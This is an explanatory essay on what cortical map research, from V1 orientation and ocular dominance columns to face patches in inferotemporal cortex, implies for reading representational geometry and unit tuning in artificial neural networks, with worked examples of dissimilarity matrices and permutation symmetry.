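# What cortical map research suggests for reading representational geometry in neural networks

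## Maps, geometry and the units of a network

Neuroscientists infer what a brain region does partly from two kinds of structure in its activity. The first is the topographic map, an arrangement found over much of the brain's surface, in which neighboring cells respond to similar things. The second is representational geometry, the set of distances between a whole population of cells' responses to different stimuli, which does not depend on where the cells lie. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, now look for this kind of geometry in language models and image classifiers, whose units, unlike brain cells, usually have no location.

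A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out brief electrical pulses at a rate that depends on those signals. Its counterpart in an artificial network is a unit, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training sets the weights.

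The tuning of a neuron or a unit is how its response varies with some property of the input. A neuron in visual cortex may fire fastest for a vertical edge, more slowly for a tilted one and hardly at all for a horizontal one. An experimenter can measure this tuning in a single cell, but finding a map requires moving the electrode and comparing cells at different locations.

### Neighbours on the cortex

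The cortex is a folded sheet a few millimetres thick, so every cell has a position on a surface. In the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, neighbouring places on the cortex correspond to neighbouring points on the retina, so neurons close together respond to light from nearby points in the visual field. This arrangement is called a retinotopic map. Inouye in Japan and, independently, Holmes and Lister in Britain discovered it by comparing the paths of bullets through soldiers' skulls with the parts of the visual field the soldiers had lost, as *Basal Dendrites of Layer-III Pyramidal Neurons do not Scale* recounts.

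The map in V1 is orderly but far from uniform in scale. According to *Unpacking the V1 map*, about half of V1 serves the central 12 degrees of the visual field, which make up less than 2 per cent of visual space. One half of the visual field, out to 90 degrees, takes up roughly 3,600 square millimetres of cortex, of which 1,800 serve the part within 12 degrees of the centre.

Touch has a map too, in the strip of cortex that receives signals from the skin. *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High* describes this map as more like a patchwork than the homunculus, the distorted little person drawn in textbooks. In the map, the hairless undersides of the five fingers lie next to one another, but the hairy backs of the same fingers sit off to the sides, and the underside of the thumb borders on a piece of the chin. When an electrode crosses one of these borders, the area of skin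 that activates the neurons it records can jump from one finger to another. Such jumps are extremely rare in visual cortex, perhaps because adjoining points on the retina nearly always receive related light, whereas one finger can easily be touched without its neighbour.

The same paper uses scans of the human brain to identify 117 regions in each hemisphere that each contain a topographic map of sight, hearing, touch or movement. Together they cover 47 per cent of the neocortex, the large outer sheet of the brain. Higher areas in the rest of the neocortex may have maps whose coordinates nobody has worked out yet, or they may have no maps.

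### Three pictures and two units

Setting aside where the cells are, suppose we show a network three pictures and two of its units have the following activations.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 6 |
| dog | 1 | 6 |
| truck | 1 | 2 |

Each row is an activity pattern. With two units, a pattern is a point on a plane, and the cat's point is 4 along and 6 up. Real layers have many more units. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* (Doshi and Konkle, 2023) uses a layer of 4,096 units in the image classifier AlexNet, so each picture is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. We can't draw a space like that, but the arithmetic is the same, and pictures that activate the units in similar ways still lie close together.

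The Euclidean distance between two patterns is the ordinary straight-line distance. Take the difference on each unit, square it, add the squares and take the root. For the cat and the truck:

$$d(\text{cat},\text{truck})=\sqrt{(4-1)^2+(6-2)^2}=\sqrt{9+16}=5$$

The cat and the dog differ only on unit 1, by 3, and the dog and the truck differ only on unit 2, by 4. A table of the distances between inputs, with one row and one column per input, is called a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM.

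| | cat | dog | truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| truck | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The representational geometry of these two units, for these three inputs, is just those distances. (In a brain they have to come from noisy measurements, which takes more care.)

If we swap the two units, so that each pattern lists unit 2 first, the cat becomes (6, 4), the dog (6, 1) and the truck (2, 1). The sum under the root for cat and truck is now 16 + 9 instead of 9 + 16, so the distance is unchanged. The other two distances don't change for the same reason, and the RDM is identical.

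Rotation is a bigger change because it mixes the units. If the axes are turned by about 53 degrees, the new first coordinate is 0.6 times unit 1 plus 0.8 times unit 2, and the new second coordinate is −0.8 times unit 1 plus 0.6 times unit 2.

| Input | New axis 1 | New axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| dog | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| truck | 2.2 | 0.4 |

The cat and the truck now differ only on the first axis, by 5. The cat and the dog differ by 1.8 on the first axis and 2.4 on the second, which gives a distance of 3. The dog and the truck differ by 3.2 and 2.4, which gives 4. The RDM is again unchanged, but the tuning is different. Unit 1 used to respond strongly to the cat and equally weakly to the other two pictures, so anyone labelling units would have called it a cat detector. After the rotation there is no cat detector, and the second axis looks like a dog detector.

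None of this depends on the numbers chosen. A rotation is a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q=I$, and for any two patterns $x$ and $y$

$$\|Qx-Qy\|^2=(x-y)^\top Q^\top Q\,(x-y)=\|x-y\|^2.$$

A matrix that merely reorders the units satisfies the same condition, so the same line of algebra covers the swap.

So nobody can recover a map from an RDM. If fifty copies of unit 1 fill the left half of a sheet and fifty copies of unit 2 fill the right half, the sheet has a cat region and an animal region. Scattering the hundred units at random removes the regions but leaves the RDM unchanged, because the RDM doesn't depend on where the units lie. Both sheets have distances of about 21, 28 and 35 (each of the old ones times the square root of 50).

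This loss also makes RDMs convenient. Because an RDM abstracts from individual neurons, researchers can compare one person with another, a monkey with a human, or a brain with a computer model without deciding which neuron corresponds to which (Lin and Kriegeskorte, *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, 2024). Correlating two RDMs in this way is called representational similarity analysis, or RSA. The hand area of cortex shows the difference between a map and representational geometry. Neighbouring fingers have neighbouring places on the map, and they also evoke more similar activity patterns than fingers further apart. *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation* notes that this similarity holds whatever the exact spatial arrangement of the patterns.

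### Why an ordinary layer has no map

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Unit 17 is next to units 16 and 18 only because software stores the units in a list. For example, a unit in the next layer might compute three times unit 1 minus unit 2, which gives 6 for the cat, −3 for the dog and 1 for the truck. If we swap units 1 and 2 along with their weights, the sum becomes minus the first number plus three times the second, and the results are still 6, −3 and 1.

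In general, a fully connected layer, where every unit receives every activation from the layer before, computes $h=\sigma(Wx+b)$. Here $W$ holds the weights, $b$ the biases, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The next layer multiplies $h$ by its own weights $V$. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the units. Since $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it:

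$$\sigma(PWx+Pb)=P\,\sigma(Wx+b)=Ph.$$

If we reorder a layer's activations $h$ with a permutation matrix $P$ and replace the next layer's weights $V$ with $VP^\top$, the next layer receives $VP^\top Ph=Vh$, exactly as before. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) applies this to every hidden layer at once. A layer of $N$ units has $N!$ orderings, and *Hyper-Representations* (2024) multiplies these counts across the hidden layers to get the number of equivalent networks. For one layer of 4,096 units, $N!$ has about 13,000 digits. Ordinary training does not favour any of these orderings, so units with similar tuning do not tend to end up side by side.

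*Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High* points out that most cortical connections stay within a millimetre, so a neuron's position affects which cells it can easily reach. Position has no such effect in a fully connected layer, because every unit connects to all the units in the layer before it.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have even less to offer a map-reader. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, go through the parts one by one. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, with hidden units like those above, and a set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. One can reorder the feed-forward units. One can reorder the heads as well, because the layer simply adds up their outputs. Between the blocks runs the residual stream, a list of numbers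 to which every block adds its result, and this one can rotate outright, provided the surrounding weights change to match. The only nonlinear step along the stream is a normalisation. In its simplest form that step rescales the whole list by its overall size, and rotation leaves size alone. (A common variant, LayerNorm, needs some rewriting first.)

As far as the network's function goes, then, the individual coordinates of the residual stream are no more natural as units than the rotated axes in the example with the cat. Feed-forward units are more natural, because their nonlinearity acts on each number separately, and mixing the numbers beforehand gives a different answer from mixing them afterwards. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a quarter turn anticlockwise takes that to (0, 1). If the quarter turn comes first, it gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. So the tuning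 of a single feed-forward unit is a real fact about the network, though the unit's place in the list is not, and an RDM discards both.

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, are a partial exception. A convolutional layer applies the same small feature detectors all over the image and keeps one grid of results, called a channel, per detector. The order of the channels is arbitrary, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists reordering them, along with reordering hidden units and attention heads, among the changes that leave the function intact. The rows and columns of each grid, however, correspond to places in the picture. *Emergence of Visual Center-Periphery Spatial Organization in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* uses this correspondence to compute a separate RDM at each position in a layer and compare each with RDMs from human visual areas. Such a network has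 retinotopy by construction, but it lacks cortex's gradual change of tuning across the sheet because every position has identical detectors. For that reason, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, describe convolutional networks as lacking topography.

### Present, used, or doing work

Someone who finds an orderly map or a neat geometry can draw conclusions of very different strength from it. The most modest is that some information is present. The usual evidence is a decoder, a rule that researchers fit in order to guess a property of the input from the activity. In the example above, "animal if unit 2 exceeds 4" never fails. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define a measure for this, sensitivity, as

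$$\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)},$$

where $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about a property $s$ and $I(s;r)$ is the part of it that the response $r$ removes. If the three pictures are equally common and the property is being an animal, unit 2 scores 1. Unit 1 scores about 0.27, since an activation of 4 settles the matter but an activation of 1 could mean the dog or the truck.

High decoding scores can be easy to get. Later stages of processing can lose information about a stimulus but cannot create any, so the category of an object must be present in some form at the earliest stages, and Pohl and colleagues note that sophisticated decoders do extract it from early visual areas. Decoding establishes that the information is there "in a format the decoder can exploit", as Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) put it in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, but the rest of the brain may contain nothing like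 that decoder. A decoder may also pick up the wrong property. If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red and all the unripe ones green, a response to redness will look like a response to ripeness.

A stronger conclusion is that the system uses the information. If unit 2 has a weight of zero in the next layer, researchers can still decode "animal" perfectly, and the RDM still has a distance of 4 between the dog and the truck, but the network treats the dog and the truck exactly alike. Recordings from the two units alone cannot reveal this, but forcing unit 2 to zero can, because the output doesn't change. Pohl and colleagues argue for causal evidence on the same grounds, since a brain area may track both stimulus and behaviour only because activity spreads to it from elsewhere. One of their examples is MT, an area of visual cortex whose neurons prefer particular directions of motion.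 When Salzman and colleagues stimulated MT neurons that preferred the same direction, the animals' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. Chemical lesions of MT in monkeys impaired the perception of motion.

Even that leaves open whether the layout, or the geometry, has any effect of its own. MT neurons with similar preferences lie close together, which makes them easier to stimulate as a group with an electrode, but the stimulation result doesn't show that the monkey would see motion any worse if the same neurons were scattered and kept the same connections. Testing the layout would require moving the cells while preserving their responses and connections. Nobody can do this in a brain, and the algebra above shows that rearranging the units in a fully connected layer has no effect.

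We can test whether geometry affects behaviour by changing the distances between activity patterns and seeing whether behaviour changes too. It might well change when activity is noisy, because patterns that are closer together are then easier to confuse. But Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that some changes to a network's weights alter these distances without changing the function the network computes.

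What can researchers rightly conclude about how a system works from its map or representational geometry, and what has tested those conclusions? Which of their methods still work in an ordinary network, whose units have no positions?

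## Columns in primary visual cortex

The best-studied maps in the cortex are those of V1, where several lie on top of the map of the retina. The idea that made them famous, the cortical column, came from research on touch. In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered fine electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that receives signals from the skin. When the electrode entered at right angles to the surface, nearly every cell along its path responded to the same kind of stimulus, such as pressure on the skin or rotation of a joint, at nearly the same place on the body. When he slanted the electrode at 45 degrees, the place shifted gradually as the electrode advanced. He inferred that cells of one kind form columns, at most half a millimetre wide, that run through all the layers of the cortex. He called the column an "elementary unit of organization". *The life of the cortical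 column* (Haueis, 2016) recounts that Mountcastle's co-workers were sceptical enough to ask not to be listed as authors.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel applied the method to the cat's V1. In 1958, after hours of recording from one cell, they inserted a glass slide into their apparatus and the cell fired in a burst. They guessed that the edge of the glass had cast a thin moving shadow on the retina, and that the cell responded only to a line at that angle. Many other V1 cells also had a preferred orientation, and cells along a track perpendicular to the cortical surface tended to share the same one, forming a group called an orientation column.

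Hubel and Wiesel found a second kind of column when they compared responses to the two eyes. Most cells in V1 respond more strongly to one eye than to the other, a property called ocular dominance. Signals from the eyes reach V1 through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain where each layer serves one eye. Hubel and Wiesel destroyed one of these layers in monkeys and stained the dying endings of its axons, the fibres that carry neurons' output, in the cortex. The endings formed stripes, separated by gaps where the other eye's axons ended. In macaques the stripes are about 0.4 millimetres wide (Takahata, 2024, *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species*).

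The boundaries of orientation columns were harder to draw because, in monkeys, the preferred orientation shifted by about 10 degrees for every 25 to 30 micrometres across the cortex. Hubel and Wiesel conceded that they had to either broaden the definition of a column or accept that the orientation system was not strictly columnar. Later researchers used optical imaging, which measures the light reflected by the exposed cortex, because active tissue reflects less. This settled the question by showing that preferred orientation changes smoothly across most of the surface, and that all the orientations are arranged around certain points in a pattern called a pinwheel.

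### From layout to function

Hubel and Wiesel thought the orientation column performed a specific computation. Cells in the geniculate nucleus respond to small round spots. If several of them, with their spots in a row, feed one cortical cell, that cell will respond to a bar at one angle and in one place. Hubel and Wiesel called it a simple cell. If several simple cells with the same angle but slightly different places feed another cell, which they called a complex cell, it will respond to the bar anywhere in a small region. They had found the cells that this scheme needs to connect stacked together, and in 1962 they proposed that each column was "a functional unit of cortex" in which the receptive fields of simple cells are built and then combined into those of complex cells.

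Hubel and Wiesel's wiring scheme was a reasonable guess, but the support for it was circular. *The life of the cortical column* points out that they had no data on the actual connections. Their recordings made the scheme plausible, and the scheme in turn made it plausible that the stacks in the recordings were units.

The proposed function of the ocular dominance stripes was stereoscopic vision, the sense of depth that comes from having two eyes. The image of a nearby object falls on slightly different places in the two retinas, and the size of this difference, called disparity, depends on the object's distance. To measure disparity, the brain must combine signals from both eyes, and the stripes put those signals side by side. The map of the visual field advances a little across each stripe, then jumps partway back at the border, where input switches to the other eye. Inputs on either side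 of a border therefore come from slightly offset points, and a cell that received both would be tuned to a disparity.

*Neural architectures for stereo vision* (Parker, Smith and Krug, 2016) takes the range of disparities to which macaque V1 neurons respond, and the area over which each neuron pools them, and converts both into millimetres of cortex. The result is a region at least 3 millimetres across. A left-eye stripe and a right-eye stripe together span only about 0.8 millimetres, so short connections across one border can't supply all the signals these neurons need. The neurons must also receive signals through long axons running sideways through the cortex. The stripes might still help at an early stage, but the circuitry for stereo vision spans a larger area than a pair of stripes.

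### Animals without the maps

In *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025) consider it nearly impossible to remove columns without severely damaging the circuit, so researchers look for animals that never had them.

Rodents such as rats, mice and squirrels have many neurons with a sharp preference for one orientation, but a neuron preferring vertical edges may sit beside one preferring horizontal edges. Neuroscientists call this a salt-and-pepper layout. Poor eyesight and a small cortex do not seem to explain why rodents lack a map. Ibbotson and Jung (2020), in *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex*, describe how researchers tested these explanations in the grey squirrel, which is active by day, has good eyesight, and has a V1 about as large as that of some animals with pinwheels. It also had a salt-and-pepper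 layout. Ibbotson and Jung add that the tree shrew has pinwheels in a V1 of 60 square millimetres, while the rabbit has none in 80.

The rodent evidence strongly suggests that the orientation column is not a necessary unit. A neuron can be tuned to orientation without a column of similarly tuned neighbours, provided it receives the right inputs. The salt-and-pepper arrangement in rodents is not completely random, though. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*, point to recent high-resolution recordings in which the tuning of mouse neurons grows less similar with distance, a weak clustering on a very small scale.

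For ocular dominance, the squirrel monkey is a better comparison with the macaque than the rat is, because rats differ from macaques in many ways besides their maps. Daniel Adams and Jonathan Horton reported in 2003 that some squirrel monkeys have ocular dominance columns like a macaque's and others have none. In one animal, part of V1 had clear columns and the rest had no sign of them. In *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns* (2006), Adams and Horton recorded from single cells in nine squirrel monkeys to look for differences between animals with and without columns. As the title indicates, cells driven by one eye can exist without columns.

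Horton and Adams had by then published the best-known attack on the whole idea, a 2005 review called *The cortical column: a structure without a function*. Marking fifty years since Mountcastle's discovery, they reported "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Their evidence came from other senses as well as vision. In many rodents, each whisker has its own small barrel-shaped cluster of cells in the cortex, but cats, raccoons and beavers have whiskers without barrels, and guinea pigs have barrels but do not sweep their whiskers to feel things. Stained sections of cortex also show no borders between columns. Horton and Adams concluded that looking for a common building block was a mistake, and that neuroscientists would have to describe the circuits of each area separately.

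If some animals do well without columns, columns are not necessary for what those animals do. They might still help in the species that have them, or do a job that other species manage differently. The evidence on depth vision is also thin. It comes from a single squirrel monkey, in which Livingstone and colleagues measured electrical responses to random-dot patterns that have depth only when viewed with both eyes. The responses indicated that the monkey saw the depth, but nobody examined its brain for columns, so it may have had them.

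### Replies and later findings

Some species have appeared to lack ocular dominance columns only because the methods missed them. The older techniques show where axons from the geniculate nucleus end, and they can miss a pattern in the activity of cortical cells. Newer methods found columns in owl monkeys, which were thought to lack them. *Monocular inhibition reveals temporal and spatial changes in gene expression* reports clear columns in all eleven adult marmosets that had one eye silenced, although marmosets were thought to lose their columns as they matured. Squirrel monkeys may also have had columns that the older methods missed.

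Li, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes*, tested whether squirrel monkey V1 has columns for each eye, using genes that switch on in a neuron within about an hour of its firing. They removed one eye from three monkeys and injected a nerve-blocking toxin into one eye of two others. They exposed four of the five to light after a night in the dark. If V1 had columns, the cells serving the working eye should have stood out as stripes or patches. In the layer that receives most of the visual input, where columns are usually clearest, the staining was even in all five animals. Patches did appear in other layers, but they lined up with a well-known set of spots in both halves of the brain, so they were probably unrelated to eye preference.

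Most of the evidence comes from the three animals with an eye removed. In the other two, the geniculate nucleus showed no difference between the eyes, which suggests that the toxin had only a moderate effect. For the argument about function, the experiment counters the objection that the method was too insensitive to detect columns, because the same method had found them in other species. Li and colleagues did not test how well the monkeys saw, so the experiment does not connect columns with depth vision. It also did not reproduce the variation between individuals that made the species so interesting. Li and colleagues suggest that their animals may have been related. They describe most squirrel monkeys as lacking columns, whereas Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, relay a figure of 30 per cent from Horton and Adams.

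Pigmented rats, but not albino rats, have patches of cells that prefer the eye on the same side of the head, and these patches run from layer 2 down to layer 6. Goltstein and colleagues looked for similar clusters in nine mice, using a microscope that records thousands of individual neurons at once. They showed moving stripes to each eye in turn and recorded an average of 5,804 visually responsive neurons per mouse in one layer of V1. Neurons favouring the same-side eye formed clusters averaging 162 micrometres across, which extended up and down into neighbouring layers. Randomly reassigning eye preferences among the neurons did not produce similar clusters.

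That is good evidence of a layout, so we can no longer simply say that rodents have no columns of any kind. Mice that judge depth with two eyes are also no longer a clean example of depth vision without ocular dominance clusters. But the clusters are weak. On a scale from −1 for cells driven only by the same-side eye to +1 for cells driven only by the opposite eye, the average inside a cluster was −0.07, which is almost even. Goltstein and colleagues say it is too early to call these the same structure as a monkey's columns. They also found no orientation map, so the point about sharply tuned neurons in a scattered layout still stands. They leave open whether ocular dominance columns have a function at all, but suggest using the variation between mice to test whether those with stronger clusters judge depth better.

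Defenders of the column also argue from how neurons respond at different points on the map. *Columnar connectome* treats columns as modular processing units, because the tens of thousands of neurons in one column share a preference and respond together to a single stimulus. This is true, but it mostly restates the map. Zhao and colleagues go further and argue that pinwheels have computational advantages. Neurons in the broad regions between pinwheel centres are sharply tuned and suited to encoding precise edges, while those near the centres are more broadly tuned and may be better at picking up textures. Some recent work suggests that activity starts at the centres and spreads outward as a wave.

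A wave like that would be a case of layout affecting the computation, since its timing depends on distance. The difference in tuning is easier to explain away. A neuron near a pinwheel centre has neighbours with many different preferences, so if it takes much of its input from nearby it will tend to be less selective. Give a neuron the same mixture of inputs from further off and it should have much the same tuning. (Reichl, Heide and colleagues, reviewing the matter in *Coordinated Optimization of Visual Cortical Maps (I) Symmetry-based Analysis* (2012), called the functional advantage of such maps unknown.)

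### The cost of axon

Even if the columnar arrangement plays no role in computation, many animals may have columns because the arrangement keeps axons short. Axons take up space in the skull, and they can be shorter when connected neurons sit close together. If neurons with similar tuning connect the most, they will end up as neighbours.

Four neurons are enough to show the effect. Suppose *a* and *b* respond to the left eye and *c* and *d* to the right, with three axons joining each same-eye pair and one joining each opposite-eye pair. We place the neurons in a row, one unit apart, first in the order *a b c d* and then with the middle two swapped, *a c b d*.

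| | Grouped: *a b c d* | Alternating: *a c b d* |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between same-eye pairs | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Distances between opposite-eye pairs | 2, 3, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 1, 1 |
| Axon joining same-eye pairs | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Axon joining opposite-eye pairs | 1 × 8 = 8 | 1 × 6 = 6 |
| Total axon | 14 | 18 |

Grouping the neurons by eye saves 4 units out of 18. With $s$ axons for each same-eye pair and $c$ for each opposite-eye pair, the totals are $2s+8c$ and $4s+6c$, so grouping saves

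$$(4s+6c)-(2s+8c)=2(s-c).$$

The saving is positive whenever same-eye connections are the more numerous, and it vanishes when the two kinds are equal.

Every neuron has the same partners in both rows, so it receives the same signals, apart from small differences in how long they take to arrive. The two rows therefore compute the same thing, but one needs less wiring. This is the reordering of units from the earlier algebra, except that the distance between units now matters because longer connections need more wiring.

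Chklovskii and Koulakov, in *Ocular dominance patterns in mammalian visual cortex*, calculated connection lengths for a whole sheet of neurons. In their model, each neuron needs a fixed number of partners from each eye and connects to the nearest ones available. On a square grid, a neuron that needs three partners from its own eye and one from the other can find all four in adjacent positions if the neurons are arranged in stripes by eye, for a total length of 4. In an evenly mixed layout, one of the partners is diagonal to it, and the total is $3+\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.41. If the neuron needs two partners from each eye, the totals are reversed, and the mixed layout has the shorter connections.

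With many connections per neuron, the model predicts that stripes need the least wiring where the two eyes have roughly equal shares of the neurons. Where one eye's share falls below about 40 per cent, its territory should break up into patches. In macaques, the eyes have equal shares near the centre of the visual field, and the pattern there is striped. Further out, the eye on the opposite side has the larger share, and the other eye's stripes give way to patches close to where its share falls to 40 per cent. In *Cebus* monkeys, the change occurs at a share between 32 and 43 per cent.

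This is a better record than the stereo account has, because alternating wide and narrow stripes would have been just as conceivable as patches. The test is still partial. Chklovskii and Koulakov judged the position of the change by eye, and they could find no measurement of the ratio of same-eye to opposite-eye connections, which their explanation depends on. They assumed the ratio was greater than one and left out the axons coming in from the geniculate nucleus.

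Rodents also pose a problem for the wiring-length account. Their cortical neurons, as Zhao and colleagues note, also connect preferentially with neurons of similar tuning, so they too should need less axon if similar neurons were grouped together. The difference may lie in the longer connections. In mammals with maps, long axons within V1 end in patches and link neurons with similar preferences. *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* (Laramée and Boire, 2015) reports that one study found such patches in squirrels and another found none. Two published models had explicitly predicted that mice would have no spatial organization for ocular dominance, and Goltstein and colleagues cite one of them as a wiring-length explanation.

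Other proposals for why some species have pinwheels rely on anatomy, not on what V1 neurons do with their inputs. One is based on the number of cells in V1. Primates and cats, which have pinwheels, have more than 30 million, while the rodents researchers have imaged, which don't, have fewer than 3 million. In between, the rabbit has nearly 6 million and no pinwheels, and the ferret has 7.6 million and has pinwheels. Ibbotson and Jung favour a different predictor, the ratio of cell density at the centre of the retina to cell density at its edge. Species with a ratio above 7 have orientation columns, and those with a ratio below 4 have scattered preferences.

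Columns may instead save nothing and be only a by-product of development. *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids* quotes Purves and colleagues, who regarded the patterns as an incidental result of the rules by which synapses, the junctions between neurons, form. Some support comes from squints, which point the eyes in different directions so that their signals no longer match. One squirrel monkey with a squint had large, clear columns, although the species often has none. The wiring-length account is also consistent with this if mismatched signals leave cells with fewer partners from the other eye. In both accounts, the layout is not itself a step in seeing.

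If similar neurons lie together because they connect the most, a column is indirect evidence of function, since it is a clue to the wiring and the wiring matters to the computation. Haueis and Margulies argue that the column should no longer be treated as the basic building block of the cortex. They discuss a possible replacement, the canonical microcircuit, which specifies which types of neuron connect to each other but gives no spatial dimensions. That kind of description could apply to a network whose units have no positions.

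A system can be organized without having a map. Mouse V1 has sharply tuned neurons and selective connections but no orientation map. The units of a fully connected layer can be just as specialized, though their order is arbitrary. Networks can develop pinwheels when training rewards neighbouring units for responding alike, which shows that the pattern can come from a constraint on layout. Position is still informative in some parts of the brain. In the temporal lobe, for example, the location of clusters of face-selective cells predicts the effect of stimulating them.

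## Face and object regions in the temporal lobe

The inferotemporal cortex (IT) is the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognize objects by sight. It lies along the side and underside of the temporal lobe, and its nearest human counterpart is the ventral temporal cortex. Some IT neurons respond strongly to faces and weakly to almost everything else. Many of these face cells are clustered, so experimenters can target them with an electrode to change their activity. This has allowed much more direct tests of function than anyone has managed with the columns of V1.

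Charles Gross discovered face cells by recording from neurons in monkeys. In 1997 Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun found a face area in the human brain, on the fusiform gyrus, a long ridge on the underside of the temporal lobe. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing many neurons. People in the scanner view faces and other objects, and researchers select the voxels that respond more to faces. This kind of contrast is called a functional localizer. Bao recounts in *The similar object spaces are represented in the primate IT cortex* that Tsao and colleagues later used fMRI on macaques, whose brains have six face patches on each side. The inferotemporal (IT) cortex also has some patches that respond more to bodies and others that respond more to places.

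### Stimulating face cells

A patch could respond to faces and still contribute nothing to seeing them. To test this, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, passed small currents into IT while two macaques judged whether a picture showed a face. Each picture appeared for 54 milliseconds under a varying amount of visual noise, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. Before stimulating a site, the researchers recorded from its neurons and scored their preference for faces with an index called $d'$:

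$$d'=\frac{M_f-M_{nf}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_f^2+\sigma_{nf}^2)/2}}$$

Here $M_f$ and $M_{nf}$ are the average responses to faces and non-faces, and the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances. If the neurons average 30 pulses a second for faces and 20 for non-faces, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases, $d'$ is 1. Afraz and colleagues called a site face-selective if it scored above 1, and 31 of their 86 sites did.

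At 19 of those 31 sites, stimulation made the monkeys choose "face" significantly more often. Only one of the other 55 sites had the same effect, and its $d'$ was 0.94, just below the cut-off. No site pushed the monkeys towards "non-face".

The size of the effect has a neat interpretation. In simplified form, the probability of a "face" answer followed the curve

$$P(\text{face})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bx+\lambda I)}},$$

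where $x$ is the percentage of the picture visible through the noise (positive for faces, negative for non-faces) and $I$ is 1 on stimulated trials and 0 otherwise. Stimulation adds $\lambda$ to the sum, and so would an extra $\lambda/b$ of visible face. Suppose $a=0$, $b=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The monkey calls pure noise a face half the time without the current and 62 per cent of the time with it, just as if 10 per cent of a face were showing through.

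The shift was larger at more face-selective sites, with a correlation of 0.64 when the current came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The correlation was not significant when the current came in the first 50 milliseconds, before IT normally responds. The shift was also larger when neurons just above and below the site preferred faces. As in the MT experiments, we'd expect this even if layout had no role in the monkey's perception, because current spreads to nearby neurons, which in a large clump are mostly face cells.

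Those monkeys could only report whether they saw a face. Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, tested whether stimulation changes how a particular face looks. Monkeys saw two pictures, one after the other, and looked left if they were the same and right if they differed. When the researchers applied current during the second picture, the monkeys almost always reported that two identical faces were different, according to Caltech, their employer at the time.

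The study's *Reporting Checklist for Nature Neuroscience* gives changes in performance of up to 90 percentage points. Across 18 sessions in two monkeys, the effect correlated with the face selectivity of the stimulated spot, at −0.72 for pairs of identical faces and 0.64 for pairs of different ones. (The signs are opposite because a bias towards answering "different" lowers accuracy on the first kind of pair and raises it on the second.)

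Stimulating face patches changed how the monkeys judged apples and cartoon houses, but had no effect on the perception of many other non-face objects. Some of the affected objects did not activate the stimulated patch at all, so the usual practice of labeling a region by what activates it would have missed them. However, the current causes activity that pictures of those objects would not, so the result doesn't show that monkeys normally use the patch to see them. The activity also spreads to connected regions, so the current doesn't act on one patch alone.

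Two other studies suggest that a site's preference is a less dependable guide to the effect of stimulating it. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes a patient with electrodes in the fusiform gyrus who saw faces distort when researchers stimulated one face-selective site. Stimulating two other face-selective sites a centimetre away caused no distortion. In *It is not just the category*, Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022) stimulated a monkey's body patch, expecting to affect mainly choices between animals and objects. The stimulation also affected choices between faces and objects and between houses and objects, and the effect varied with where the answer targets were on the screen.

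### Silencing small sites

Silencing a patch is a better test of whether the animal needs it. In *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017) injected muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons, into one of the 12 face patches in the macaque brain. The monkeys became worse at finding faces, even though they could move their eyes freely and the matching patch on the other side still worked. Injections outside the patch did not have this effect.

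A large part of IT lies outside any known patch. In *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT*, Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019) chose 25 sites on the underside of IT in two monkeys, without selecting for any preference. They injected each site with enough muscimol to silence a region about 2.5 millimetres across. The monkeys saw one of five objects (a dog, a bear, an elephant, a chair or a plane) for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two objects they had seen. The trials mixed 6 or 10 of these pairings, which gave a pattern of deficits across pairings for each site.

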